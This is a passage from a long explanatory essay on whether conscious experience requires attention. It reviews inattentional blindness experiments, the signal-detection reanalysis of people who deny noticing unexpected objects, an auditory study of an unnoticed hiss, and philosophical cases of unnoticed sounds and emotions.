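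However, if people experience features across the whole display, they have experience outside focal attention. Myers's first answer to this objection is that people have access to their impression of the scene, since they can report it, but that does not show that the impression needs attention. His second answer is that people spread some attention over the scene, and that judgements about a whole group take little of it. He supports this with the finding by Cohen and colleagues that harder tasks impair the perception of scenes. He therefore holds that experience requires some attention, focal or diffuse, and he can accept most of what the dual-task experiments are good evidence for.

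### Absorbed in an activity

In *Consciousness without Attention* (2015), the philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings judged the evidence from gist and from overflow inconclusive and proposed another case of consciousness without attention, which she called conscious entrainment. In this state, a person is absorbed in an activity, and what they perceive keeps it going from moment to moment. An experienced pianist playing a familiar piece might be an example. Each phrase prompts the next, and the pianist does not decide what to concentrate on but is surely conscious of the music.

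Koch and Tsuchiya instead classify practised movements of this sort, such as running on a mountain trail, as needing neither top-down attention nor experience, and cite evidence that athletes perform better when distracted from their technique. But a runner could be unaware of how they place their feet and still be vividly aware of the path, which is the only awareness Jennings's argument requires.

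The obvious reply is that the pianist is attending to the music without effort. Jennings can say that attention is something a person directs, and that the pianist has stopped directing anything. On that definition she may well be right, and the pianist would be a counterexample to theories on which experience requires deliberate, top-down attention. But most theorists who think that experience requires attention also count bottom-up attention, and music that holds someone's attention seems a clear case of it. People absorbed in playing also tend to miss other things, such as a voice from the next room. If their brains favour the music over the voice, they are attending to the music in the ordinary selective sense, even if this takes little effort.

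## Unexpected objects that people deny noticing

People absorbed in one thing can miss another in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In experiments on inattentional blindness, the object comes as a surprise and the experimenter asks about it only after it has gone, whereas people in the dual-task experiments knew that a photograph would appear and that they would have to judge it. Many researchers take the results on inattentional blindness as evidence that people experience nothing without attention.

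In experiments described in their 1998 book, Arien Mack and Irvin Rock showed people a cross and asked which of its arms was longer. After a few such trials, an extra shape appeared with the cross, a little way from the centre of gaze. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, more than 80 per cent of people in some versions of the experiment said no.

The best-known example is a film that Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris made in 1999. Viewers counted how often the players in white shirts passed a basketball. A woman in a gorilla suit was in view for five seconds as she walked through the players, and about half the viewers did not report her. Simons and Chabris asked four increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the viewer had seen a gorilla walk across the screen. Only one person who left the gorilla out of the first answer mentioned it in a later one.

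### From "no" to no experience

Supporters of global workspace theory, Prinz's theory and attention schema theory have all used these experiments to argue that experience requires attention. They reason that the object was large and easy to see, and that people would have reported it if they had been attending to it. But people were attending to something else and said that they noticed nothing. They conclude that these people did not experience the object. Neuroscientists also rely on part of this argument when they distract people to record how the brain responds to things that people do not experience.

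The inference from "I noticed nothing" to "I experienced nothing" is doubtful. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* lists several reasons why people might deny noticing an object they saw. They might be unsure that they saw anything, or think that what they saw wasn't unusual. They might also worry that the experimenter will ask them to identify it, or will conclude that they weren't concentrating on the task.

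### Seen and at once forgotten

In 1999 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe proposed that people see the unexpected object but immediately forget it, which he called inattentional amnesia. He argued that people need attention to store what they see, so without it they have nothing left to report when asked. If Wolfe is right, these experiments are evidence for overflow instead of against it, because people briefly experience things that they never get to use.

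In 1997, Cathleen Moore and Howard Egeth found that a background pattern that produces a visual illusion changes how people judge the length of lines, even when they cannot report the pattern. The visual system must have registered the pattern, but an unconscious process could also have distorted the judgement, so the result does not show that people consciously saw the pattern and then forgot it.

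*Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving-simulator study that gives better evidence of forgetting. People deciding whether to pull out at a junction sometimes failed to report an approaching motorcycle even after looking straight at it, and these failures were related to how many times they had moved their heads since. Later views of the road may have interfered with their memory of the motorcycle. However, the drivers were looking for traffic, so they were probably attending to the motorcycle when they looked at it. People can evidently forget what they attended to a moment ago, but it doesn't follow that they also experience and forget things they never attended to.

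Emily Ward and Brian Scholl argued in 2015 that people fail to see unexpected objects, rather than seeing and then forgetting them, because people can miss such objects repeatedly. But Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, still asks whether the failure is blindness or amnesia.

Forgetting is one of six failures that Nartker and her co-authors distinguish. The table adds what each failure would mean for the claim that experience requires attention.

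| What goes wrong | Did the person experience the object? | Bearing on whether experience requires attention |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the object and forgets it | Yes | Counts against it |
| The person has an impression of the object but is too unsure to report it | Yes, perhaps faintly | Counts against it |
| The person sees the object without noticing it | Yes, if this is possible | Counts against it |
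| Vision is degraded, so that a gorilla looks like a dark smudge | In part | Attention affects how much people experience |
| The brain processes the object unconsciously | No | Fits it |
| The visual system registers nothing | No | Fits it, unless the person merely blinked |

The question of overflow is close to the question of whether people can see something without noticing it at all. Failures of perception, confidence and memory can also occur together. If inattention reduces a gorilla to a smudge, people have good reason to be unsure that they saw anything, and a smudge is easy to forget.

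### Asking people to guess

In 2025 the same four researchers, Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone, Egeth and Ian Phillips, published five online experiments with more than 25,000 participants to test whether people who deny noticing an object can still say something about it. Each person had only one critical trial, because once people have answered a question about an unexpected object, they look out for the next one.

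The first experiment followed Mack and Rock's design. People judged which arm of a cross was longer on three trials. On the fourth, a vertical red line also appeared near the left or right edge of the display for a fifth of a second. The researchers first asked whether people had noticed anything unusual. They then told everyone that there had been a red line and asked which side it was on, or for a guess if they did not know. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual, and 63.6 per cent of these deniers picked the correct side, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.51, where zero would mean that their answers were unrelated to the line's position.

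In the second experiment the line was red or blue, and people had to name its colour. Of the deniers, 58.5 per cent were right. Of the people who were shown no extra line, 78 per cent guessed "blue". The percentage of correct answers can therefore mislead, because anyone who favours blue will do well whenever the line is blue. Sensitivity (d′) takes account of such preferences, and for the deniers it was 0.38.

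Researchers usually calculate d′ from many answers by one person. Because each participant answered only once, Nartker and her co-authors pooled the answers and treated them as coming from one observer, whom they call a "super subject". The 107 deniers in the first experiment count as one observer with 107 trials. The method assumes that all participants require the same amount of evidence, although people differ in this. Such differences don't affect a choice between left and right. For questions about colour or shape, they would make the estimated sensitivity too low, so they can't explain why it was above zero.

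The pooled score of 63.6 per cent doesn't show how the information was spread among the deniers. It could arise if about 27 per cent of them knew where the line was and the others guessed, or if all of them had a slight inkling. A wrong answer also doesn't show that a particular person was blind to the line, since they might have had some information about it and still chosen wrongly.

The third experiment tested whether people who denied noticing the line could locate it only if they were unsure of their denial. People rated their confidence in their yes-or-no answer from 0 to 3 before choosing a side. Of the 5,296 people in the analysis, 204 were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. Their d′ for locating the line was still 0.34, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.60. This corresponds to about 60 per cent correct if people favour neither side.

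### Objects in view for five seconds

A fifth of a second is a short time to see a line, so the last two experiments used an object that stayed on the screen for five seconds, like the gorilla. Black and white squares moved around a grey rectangle for about 17 seconds, and people counted how often the squares of one colour bounced off its sides. On the third trial, a circle or triangle crossed the display for most participants. Everyone then said whether they had noticed something new and guessed its colour, shape and which side it had appeared on.

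In the fourth experiment the new shape was black or white, like the squares. People missed it 87 per cent of the time when its colour matched the squares they were ignoring, but only 29 per cent of the time when it matched the ones they were counting. They could therefore guess the colour without having seen the shape. Someone who was counting white squares and noticed nothing could reason that they would probably have noticed a white shape, so it must have been black. Most people who denied noticing the shape would be right if they reasoned like this, so the high sensitivity to colour in this experiment, a d′ of 0.82, is hard to interpret.

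The fifth experiment removed the problem by having everyone count white squares and making the new shape orange or green. Of the 8,069 people shown it, 2,339 denied noticing it. These people did better than chance on its colour (d′ = 0.12) and shape (d′ = 0.23), but not on its location (d′ = 0.03). The researchers had not expected people to do well on location, because everything in the display kept moving.

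These effects are small. For someone with no preference for either answer, a d′ of 0.12 corresponds to about 52 per cent correct, and 0.23 to about 55 per cent. The effects were detectable only because so many people took part. The shape had also been gone for about seven seconds when the trial ended, and people had to report their count before they were asked about the shape. Some may have known more about it while it was on the screen than they could remember afterwards.

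The results count against the simplest version of Wolfe's account, on which people who denied noticing the object saw it but retained nothing about it. As a group, they retained some information about the object, though they may still have forgotten most of what they saw.

### How much evidence people wanted

Including participants who were shown no extra object made it possible to measure people's criterion for saying yes, which requires two rates. The hit rate (H) is the share of people who said yes when there was an object. The false-alarm rate (FA) is the share who said yes when there was none. In the fifth experiment, H was 71.0 per cent and FA, after a small standard correction, was 7.3 per cent.

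The calculation again treats the evidence as normally distributed, here with the same spread whether or not there is an object. Each rate is converted into a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it. For 71.0 per cent, z is 0.553, and for 7.3 per cent it is −1.454. Sensitivity is the difference between the two, and the criterion (c) is half their sum with the sign reversed:

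d′ = z(H) − z(FA) = 0.553 + 1.454 ≈ 2.01

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)] = −½ × (0.553 − 1.454) ≈ 0.45

A criterion (c) of zero means that people were as likely to miss an object as to report one that was not there. A positive c is conservative, meaning that people leaned towards saying no. The criterion was also conservative in the second experiment (0.31) and more so in the fourth (0.85), even though the shape there stayed on the screen for five seconds.

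If people's sensitivity had stayed at 2.01 but c had been zero instead of 0.45, they would have missed about 16 per cent of the objects instead of 29 per cent, and about 16 per cent of the people who were shown no object would have reported one. On this model, caution accounts for a little under half of the denials, and the rest came from people who had so little evidence of an object that they would have said no even with a neutral criterion.

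One of the journal's reviewers doubted that the model suits these experiments. At a hit rate of 71 per cent, the reviewer calculated, c would be zero only if 29 per cent of the people shown no object had claimed to notice one, which is hard to imagine. The researchers replied that the theory behind the calculation works well in many fields, and that 7 per cent in this experiment and 11 per cent in the second did report objects that were not there. The reviewer's figure also holds the hit rate fixed, which understates people's sensitivity. With sensitivity fixed instead, the figure is 16 per cent, which is still high.

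People also have good reason to be cautious about reporting unexpected objects, since these are rare. With such a conservative criterion, a "no" is poor evidence that someone had no impression of the object.

### What the reviewers disputed

The journal eLife published the reviews of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* with the researchers' replies. The same reviewer argued that the results only slightly lower the estimated rate of blindness to the object. In the first experiment, 39 deniers chose the wrong side. If they were guessing, about the same number of deniers probably guessed correctly, which leaves 29 who may have known the answer. Counting those 29 as having noticed the line lowers the rate of blindness from 28.6 to 20.9 per cent. The last column of the table gives the reviewer's corrected rates for all five experiments.

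| Experiment | Unexpected object | Denied noticing it | Deniers' sensitivity (d′) | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line | 28.6% | Side 0.51 | 20.9% |
| 2 | Red or blue line | 27.7% | Colour 0.38 | 23.0% |
| 3 | Red line | 30.9% | Side 0.34 (most confident deniers only) | 27.3% |
| 4 | Black or white shape | 57.3% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 | 39.7% (colour), 52.6% (shape), 55.1% (side) |
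| 5 | Orange or green shape | 29.0% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 | 27.6% (colour), 26.4% (shape), 28.7% (side) |

Apart from the unreliable colour result in the fourth experiment, the correction never exceeds eight percentage points. The researchers object that the correction sorts people into those who saw the object and those who saw nothing. They think that perception and awareness come in degrees, so studies should measure how sensitive people were rather than how many saw the object. Simons, who was not involved, also says in The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests* that awareness is not all-or-nothing.

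Some independent evidence supports the graded account. Chia-Chien Wu and Wolfe asked people to keep track of up to 32 objects and then click on the location of one of them. People often missed with their first click, but when they could keep clicking they found the object in far fewer attempts than random guessing would take, so they had partial knowledge that a single click did not reveal. But these people were trying to follow the objects, and the people who denied noticing an unexpected object each gave only one answer, so we can't tell whether their knowledge was partial in the same way. Their scores fit both the reviewer's correction and the graded account. Even on the reviewer's reading, some people who would normally count as blind to the object had information about it.

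The result for the 204 people who were highly confident that they hadn't noticed the line matters most, because hesitation cannot easily explain it. But 18 of them also said they were highly confident about which side the line was on, and 14 of those 18 were right. The reviewer thought that these 18 had probably misread the confidence scale, and that without them the group would perform at chance.

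The researchers answer that the two ratings are compatible. A radiologist can be almost sure that a scan shows no tumour and still be sure that, if there is one, it is not malignant. They also argue that if people were misreading the scale, those who noticed the line should have misread it too. But only 28 of the 2,677 people who were highly confident that they had noticed something gave the lowest rating for its side. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the 18 people, the group still scored above chance, though by slightly less.

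A rough calculation supports them. About 121 of the 204 people were right. Removing the 18, of whom 14 were right, leaves about 107 correct out of 186, or 58 per cent. The reviewer also suggested removing only the 14 who were right, but that would be unfair because it would exclude people for answering correctly.

Two doubts remain. First, people who were sure they had noticed something outnumbered the sure deniers by 13 to one. If fewer than one in a hundred of them clicked "no" by accident, they could account for all 18 contradictory answers. But four of the 18 chose the wrong side, which people who had clearly seen the line should rarely do. Second, the 601 deniers who gave the next-highest confidence rating had a d′ of only 0.05, which is not reliably above zero. If confidence in having noticed nothing reflects how little a person perceived, the most confident deniers should have done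 worse than this group, but they did better. The difference may be due to chance, but the d′ of 0.34 needs to be replicated before it can support strong conclusions.

Most experiments on inattentional blindness end with a full-attention trial, which checks that people can see the object when they look out for it, but the researchers left this trial out. They explain that others use it to exclude people who miss the object even then, a practice they consider controversial, and that their own tasks were standard ones already known to occupy attention. They add that people watching for an orange or green shape could hardly overlook it when it was on the screen for five seconds.

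The reviewer seems right that an experimenter can run these trials without excluding anyone, and the results would have been useful, especially because people took part at home on screens of different sizes. Without them, we can't tell how many people missed the red line because they were attending to the cross and how many because they blinked or looked away. The omission makes it harder to say how far deniers' attention was withdrawn, but it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that they had information about the object.

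Another reviewer, Michael Cohen, who led the virtual-reality study of missing colour at the edge of vision, listed 18 earlier studies to show that many experimenters already ask more than one question. The researchers reply that most of these extra questions also require a yes or no, and that people may not want to take back their first answer. That reluctance could explain why almost nobody in the gorilla experiment changed their answer. But they would also have answered consistently if they had not seen the gorilla, so their consistency is not evidence for either view. The researchers have a stronger objection to studies that counted people as having seen the object only if they could describe it, since someone who says they saw something but cannot name its colour is not blind to it.

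The wording of the question may also matter. In the first three experiments, the researchers asked about anything "unusual". Some people who denied noticing the line may have seen it but thought it didn't count, because coloured lines are ordinary in psychology experiments. The researchers dropped the word in the last two experiments and still found some sensitivity, though much less in the fifth than in the first. The tasks differed in many other ways, but misunderstanding the question could explain part of the larger effect in the first experiment.

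**Correct guesses without experience.** Cohen also compared the results with masked priming, in which people say that they did not see a briefly shown picture but guess its features better than chance. The red line may have influenced people's guesses in the same way, without their experiencing it, and the researchers accept this possibility. Their main claim is only that the deniers had information about the object, and they removed a sentence from their earlier draft that said the inattentionally blind "can see after all". They still favour the view that the deniers had some experience of it, because they think we should presume that healthy people who deliberately answer a question about something are conscious of it, unless there is good reason to think otherwise. They call their claim about experience tentative and secondary, so The Transmitter's headline is stronger than what they claim.

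Their presumption is weaker here than in most cases, because these people had just said they noticed nothing. A conservative criterion explains how someone could say this and still have had a faint experience. It does not show that they had one, because people could also apply a conservative criterion to evidence they processed unconsciously. The same problem arises for above-chance guesses in general.

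### Asking half a second later

Another of the journal's reviewers found the guesses unsurprising, because the brain is already known to process much of what people miss. For example, people who miss an unexpected pattern of lines show one of the same early brain responses as people who notice it. The difficulty is finding out which brain activity goes with experience and which goes only with reporting it.

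Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026), in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, had people play a video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of the trials, the game paused half a second after the picture appeared, and people said whether they had just seen one. The researchers trained a computer program to predict these answers from brain activity, then used it to sort the other trials, on which they hadn't asked.

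When people reported seeing a picture, the researchers found one brain response at about 220 to 270 milliseconds and a second from about 320 to 550 milliseconds. A later response, the P3b, came only after the question. On trials without a question, those the program classified as "seen" had both earlier responses but no sign of the P3b. Pitts and his co-authors suggest that the P3b reflects the act of reporting, and that awareness may require the second response.

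The design leaves much less time for forgetting than the gorilla film does. By their own account, people were still unaware of some pictures half a second after they appeared. Slow forgetting is therefore an unlikely explanation, but Wolfe proposed that people forget almost at once, and half a second may be long enough for that. The pictures were also less unexpected than the gorilla, because the repeated questions gave people reason to watch for them.

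The study also has the problem with yes-or-no answers. The program was trained to identify "unseen" trials from those on which people said no, so if some of those people had faint experiences that they were too cautious to report, it would sort similar trials as unseen. The second stage might then mark the point at which people have enough evidence to say yes, and some experience might occur before it. The program also sorted trials by their brain activity, so finding the early responses again on the trials without a question is less informative than finding no P3b.

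### Information that people could use

The findings about deniers are less relevant to overflow than they might seem. Like the people who reported animals in the dual-task experiments, deniers who pick the correct side of the screen have access to the information they report, at least once the question prompts them to look for it.

A defender of overflow could reply that people experienced the line without noticing it, and accessed it only when the question brought some of what remained into working memory. This may be right, but the scores would be the same if people had accessed a faint impression straight away and judged it too weak to mention. The conservative criterion fits this second explanation at least as well, because being too unsure to say yes implies having some impression to be unsure about.

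The findings are more relevant to the claim that experience requires attention, but they don't show that it is false. The deniers may have experienced nothing, and those who did experience the object may have given it some attention. Counting bounces requires watching squares move all over the rectangle, so a new shape crossing the same area probably gets some of that attention even if nobody concentrates on it. But the classic argument depends on the deniers having experienced nothing, and their denials are no longer enough to establish that.

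## Sounds and emotions noticed only afterwards

In the inattentional blindness experiments, the experimenter told people that they had missed something, but in everyday life people sometimes find out for themselves. A noise stops and they realise that it had been going on for some time, or they think back over a meeting and decide that they were angry throughout. In an example Block gave in 1995, someone deep in conversation suddenly realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for a while. Block holds that this person experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon.

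### From noticing now to hearing then

Block's conclusion depends on inferring earlier experience from later noticing. When the person notices the drill at noon, it seems to them that the noise was already there and that they were already hearing it. The simplest explanation is that they were. But before noon the drill played no part in what they thought, said or decided to do, so if they were hearing it, they had experience without access. Since they were attending to the conversation, they apparently also had experience without focal attention.

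Block says the person might realise at noon that there has been a noise, and might also realise that they have been experiencing it. He is mainly interested in the first realisation, because it involves access to the noise without any thought about experience. But someone could know that there has been a noise without having heard it, for example from a half-dug trench in the road. The evidence for earlier experience therefore has to come from the second realisation, which is a judgement about one's own past. Block accepts that he is relying on introspection, which he calls "the first word" on experience though not the last. He thinks the example puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that experience and access always occur together.

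Three other explanations fit what the person thinks at noon. One is that they may have attended faintly to the drill throughout, since a deafening noise is hard to shut out completely. In that case they heard it with some attention, and they might have reported hearing it if anyone had asked at five to twelve.

Alternatively, they may have registered the drilling unconsciously and recovered it from memory. A pupil who has not been listening can often repeat the teacher's last few words on request, apparently from a brief record of the sound. Someone who recovered the last few seconds of drilling this way could easily mistake that record for a memory of consciously hearing it.

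Alternatively, the brain may have constructed the experience at the moment of noticing. The person would then hear the drill for the first time at noon, but as a sound already in progress, and so have a false impression of what the previous half-hour was like. This would require postdiction over a much longer period than the fraction of a second that Phillips proposed for Sperling's letters.

### A noise that stops

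In *Experiencing without knowing*, Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment around this kind of discovery. Their everyday example is the hum of a refrigerator. Someone absorbed in work would deny hearing it, yet when the compressor cuts out they notice the change and can say what the hum was like. To show experience without access, the researchers wanted people to lack access to a sound while it played, then show afterwards that they had experienced its quality, in a way that unconscious processing could not explain.

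Each trial began with a mixture of sounds, such as a cat, a siren and a steady tone. Two-thirds of the 48 trials also included pink noise, a hiss about as loud as a whisper. While people answered questions such as "Do you hear cats?", the other sounds stopped one by one until only the hiss remained. The experimenters then asked, "Do you hear something?" After people answered and rated their confidence, the hiss stopped abruptly, and the experimenters asked whether they had noticed any change. Finally, people heard two different hisses and chose the one that had been playing, guessing if they had to.

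The researchers tested 103 people and analysed the results of 40 who, on at least four trials, denied hearing the hiss and then noticed a change when it stopped. The table covers the trials with a hiss. The paper gives accuracy as odds, and the last column shows these as percentages. Odds of 2.42 to 1, for example, mean 2.42 right answers for every wrong one, or 71 per cent.

| Heard the hiss while it played? | Noticed a change when it stopped? | Share of trials | Chose the right hiss |
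|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 57.2% | 82% |
| No | Yes | 24.0% | 71% |
| No | No | 18.8% | 54% (20 people) |

The middle row is the laboratory counterpart of the refrigerator example. People who had just said they heard nothing could still tell fairly well which hiss had been playing, so they had kept information about its quality as well as noticing a change. In a pilot study with 14 people and three hisses to choose from, they were right on 66 of 130 such trials, compared with about 43 expected from guessing.

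### Could people have heard it unconsciously?

Amir and colleagues used the bottom row to test for unconscious hearing. The hiss was physically the same whether or not people noticed it stop, so the researchers reasoned that unconscious processing should have been the same too. If that processing were enough to identify the hiss, people should also have done well when they noticed nothing, but they did no better than chance.

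This comparison is weaker than it looks. Only 20 people had enough trials on which they noticed nothing. Their accuracy was roughly 65 per cent when they noticed the hiss stop and 54 per cent when they did not, a difference that barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048). The margin of error on the 54 per cent figure extends to about 62 per cent.

Another problem with the reasoning is that the same sound may not affect the brain equally on every trial. People were probably more likely to notice the hiss stop when their auditory systems had registered it strongly, so sorting the trials by what people noticed may also have sorted them by how much they had heard unconsciously. Noticing the hiss stop could also have prompted people to search a record of the sound that they would otherwise have ignored, much as a late cue helps people retrieve a rectangle from visual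 memory.

A second experiment tested whether people could work out what the hiss was like from its ending alone. Forty other people listened to a one-second tone followed by 30, 40 or 50 milliseconds of hiss, so they heard little more than its ending. On trials where they reported hearing at least some of the hiss, they chose correctly about 53 per cent of the time for the two shorter hisses and 58 per cent for the longest. All three scores were well below the 71 per cent in the main experiment.

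This result counts against the idea that people constructed the sound from its ending alone, but they could still have used the ending together with an unconscious record. In the main experiment the hiss had been playing since the start of the trial, so the auditory system had much longer to register it. The second experiment also provides some evidence of unconscious hearing, because people who said they had heard none of the 50-millisecond hiss still chose correctly about 54 per cent of the time, slightly more often than chance.

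### What the denials meant

The denials may not show that people had no access to the hiss. As in the studies of unexpected objects, people had to answer yes or no, and some may have had a faint impression that they did not think worth reporting. Their confidence in saying no averaged 3.88 out of 5 on trials where they later noticed the hiss stop, and 4.19 on trials where they did not. The gap is small, but we would expect one if people sometimes said no despite a faint impression.

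People were also most likely at the beginning to deny hearing something and then notice a change when the hiss stopped. In the first four trials with a hiss, this was more common than hearing it while it played, but afterwards it was less common. Perhaps people at first took the hiss for part of the room and did not count it as "something". Amir and colleagues say that participants realised afterwards that they had been hearing the sound, but participants were asked only whether they had noticed a change. Someone can notice that a room has become quieter without remembering what they heard before.

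If the researchers are right about what people experienced, their result concerns access much more than attention. Block's talker is attending to a conversation, whereas the people in this experiment were listening for any sound, and the hiss was the only one playing. They were therefore attending to what they could hear, even if they did not single out the hiss. The hiss would also have been less accessible than Sperling's letters, because a tone could make any of the letters reportable, but listening for sounds did not make the hiss reportable while it lasted.

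Trials of the crucial kind made up only 12.3 per cent of those with a hiss across all 103 people, which Amir and colleagues take to suggest that experience without access is the exception. They also concede that they have not fully ruled out unconscious processing, and that doing so may be impossible because nobody agrees on how it differs from experience without access.

Liad Mudrik, one of the researchers, has since adopted a different interpretation. In 2025, Mudrik and colleagues used the refrigerator's hum as an example of content that stays unconscious until the person gains access to it. Their account is the explanation that appeals to memory, with the addition that the hum becomes conscious in retrospect, when it stops and the person thinks back. Until then, on their view, it has the right structure for an experience but is not one.

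The new interpretation comes from Mudrik and colleagues making access a condition of consciousness, not from new data. Phillips objects (*In defense of a distinction*) that nobody can refute experience without access by making access part of the definition. We could adopt the definition and still ask whether it was like anything to be in the room while the refrigerator hummed. Phillips is right, but calling the crucial trials "phenomenal", as the 2023 paper does, doesn't show that people experienced anything on them either.

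### Unpleasantness that nobody noticed

Philosophers who study pleasure and pain use a similar refrigerator example to ask whether people can feel bad without knowing it. Fanciullo's *Unconscious Pleasure as Dispositional Pleasure* quotes a 2008 version by Dan Haybron, in which a refrigerator whines because of a bad bearing. Its owner has stopped noticing the whine, but when the compressor switches off, the silence is glorious. Haybron concludes that the whine had been spoiling the owner's experience all the while. He says the same of stress and anxiety, which people sometimes discover only from their physical symptoms. He thinks tension may make a person's day worse even if they never notice they are tense.

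This goes further than Block's claim about the drill, because the owner is supposed to have felt displeasure as well as heard a sound. The evidence for the displeasure is the owner's relief when the whine stops, which would be hard to explain if the whine had not been unpleasant.

The replies that Fanciullo discusses resemble the rival explanations of the drill. Chris Heathwood thinks the owner was weakly aware of the whine, meaning only that they would notice if it stopped. Fred Feldman thinks the owner felt nothing unpleasant until the compressor began to shut down. In his view, the change then caught the owner's attention, and the fading whine was briefly annoying before the silence brought pleasure. Ben Bramble objects to Heathwood that the owner notices the relief first. Fanciullo makes the same objection to Feldman, since the original story includes no moment of annoyance. Fanciullo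 thinks such experiences seem unpleasant only because the owner is disposed to find them so. On this view, the whine was not yet unpleasant because the owner had not noticed it, though they would have disliked it if they had.

Heathwood's standard for weak awareness is too easy to meet to show that anyone experienced the whine. A passenger who has dozed off in a car may wake when the engine stops. Their brain must have registered the engine somehow, but it doesn't follow that they were hearing it in their sleep. Relief is better evidence because it suggests that the noise had some bad effect, but that effect may have been bodily. A steady whine might keep someone's muscles slightly tense, and the end of that tension might feel good even if the tension had not felt like anything.

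Haybron thinks moods are more than feelings. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, Haybron (2022) says his earlier theory held that being happy consists largely of dispositions, such as a tendency to be relaxed or cheerful. Someone who was easily alarmed all week can therefore truly say they were anxious all week, even if they felt anxious only now and then. So people who discover that they have been in a mood may have discovered a disposition rather than a feeling they had overlooked.

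### Angry without knowing it

Suppose a colleague questions Anna's figures in a meeting, and she snaps at him. Someone asks whether she is angry. She says no, and means it. On the way home she realises she had been angry from the moment he spoke.

If we apply Block's inference, Anna experienced anger during the meeting but had no access to it. Her case raises a difficulty that the drill and the shirt collar do not. Mentioning the collar is enough to make the wearer notice how it feels, but Anna denied being angry even when someone asked about her feelings. Either she looked for anger and found none, or she found something and misdescribed it, or her attention stayed on her colleague despite the question.

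Lambie and Marcel (2002), in *Consciousness and the varieties of emotion experience*, distinguish phenomenology, which is what an emotion is like for the person having it, from awareness, a second level at which the person is aware of having that experience. Anna could have had the first without the second, which would explain her denial without supposing that she felt nothing. They use the distinction to sort out reports of "unconscious" emotion, some of which may involve no feeling at all and others a feeling the person is not aware of.

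They also propose that what an emotion is like depends on how the person attends. A person can attend to the world or to themselves, and be immersed in the situation or detached from it. They can take in the situation as a whole or analyse its parts, and can evaluate what has happened or focus on what to do about it. In the meeting, Anna is probably immersed and attending to the world. If she is evaluating, her colleague seems insulting, and if she is focused on action, he seems to need putting in his place. On the way home she is detached and attending to herself, and notices a tight jaw and a wish to go on arguing. Both could be experiences of anger, though they have little in common.

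The psychologist Nico Frijda develops this idea in *Emotion experience* (2005). He argues that during an emotional event, people typically experience the world, or themselves, as emotionally meaningful. This experience is nonreflective, meaning that they aren't thinking about their emotion. They notice the state of their body as such only when they step back and examine themselves. In Frijda's view, information from the body contributes to every emotional experience but need not be at its centre. So even if Anna was right that she wasn't aware of a pounding heart, she may have been wrong to conclude that she wasn't feeling angry.

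### A mistaken description of one's own feelings

Jonathan Schooler similarly distinguishes having an experience from explicitly recognising that one is having it. In *Splitting consciousness*, Winkielman and Schooler (2011) call this recognition meta-awareness, and compare an employee who fails to notice his anger with a student who fails to notice that her mind has wandered from her book. The student's daydream is an experience, but she often realises that she has been daydreaming only after turning several pages.

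They describe two ways meta-awareness can fail. People may not take stock of their experience for a while, or they may take stock and get it wrong. Both could have happened to Anna, who had not considered how she felt until someone asked, and then gave the wrong answer. UCSB's *Emotion*, a web page from Schooler's laboratory, gives a more comical example of the second failure, in which someone shouts that they are not angry.

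The comparison with daydreaming makes it plausible that Anna felt angry without realising it, but it does not support overflow. Winkielman and Schooler say that conscious content is typically available for wide and flexible use, including report and the deliberate control of behaviour. A daydreamer uses the contents of the daydream, because each thought leads to the next. Anna also used the content of her anger. She thought her colleague had treated her unfairly, chose her retort accordingly and could have explained what he had done wrong. She had access to what she was angry about, but not to the fact that she was angry.

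Anna's case supports overflow only if part of what she felt was unavailable for her to use. She may have had such a feeling, perhaps a heat or pressure that never influenced her thoughts. But her later realisation is poor evidence for it, because she could have reached that conclusion by remembering what she said and how her colleague had seemed to her.

### Where her attention was

Anna's case may not be stronger evidence for experience without focal attention, even though she was not attending to her anger. If Frijda is right, she may have felt it by attending to her colleague and his question. He looked smug, and the question sounded like an accusation. If that is what being angry was like at that moment, the experience was in the focus of her attention, but she did not think of it as an emotion. A theory on which experience requires attention can easily accept this.

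Some psychologists and philosophers would deny that Anna could feel anger without being aware of it. Reisenzein and Doering (2009), in *Ten Perspectives on Emotional Experience*, note a long tradition that holds that people are immediately aware of all their conscious states, including emotions. On this view, Anna's sincere denial shows that she felt no anger, unless she misunderstood the question or was thinking of a stronger emotion. The view is hard to reconcile with the example of the daydreaming student if "aware" means explicitly recognising one's state, but easier if it means only the thin awareness that Block himself allows.

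Anna might also have been angry without feeling it. Giorgio Marchetti discusses a case from Jesse Prinz in which someone lying in bed hears a window break. They listen intently for a burglar until they hear the cat, and only then notice that their heart is racing and their body is tense. Prinz says that they were afraid all along but did not feel it, because listening took all their attention. Similarly, Anna's pulse and tone of voice may have changed without her feeling angry while she concentrated on the argument. She would then be right to say later that she had been angry, but wrong if she meant that she had felt it. Some experiments seem to show that unconscious emotional reactions can influence behaviour.

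The listener in the burglar story did not notice their heart, but the silence in the house may have seemed menacing, and Frijda would count that as an experience of fear. Prinz's description assumes that feeling fear means feeling its effects on the body. People who disagree about this assumption can therefore accept every detail of the story and still disagree about whether the listener felt fear.

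### Attention as the source of the feeling

Marchetti (2026), in *Conscious experience and emotion*, explains such cases with a theory that nothing is conscious without attention. He supposes that attention draws on a limited supply of energy in the brain. When attention processes something, it changes the energy level in the area responsible, and this change produces the experience. His main example is pain. A signal of injury captures attention and interrupts whatever the person was doing, and he holds that pain consists of this interruption.

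His theory adds a step for emotions. The object first produces an affective response, a sense that it is good or bad for the person. If the response is strong enough, it shifts attention from the object to the self. The brain compares the person's state with a set point, a level it treats as normal, and the person feels the deviation as an emotion. The remark produced a negative response in Anna, but her attention stayed on her colleague. She felt anger only when her attention turned to herself on the way home.

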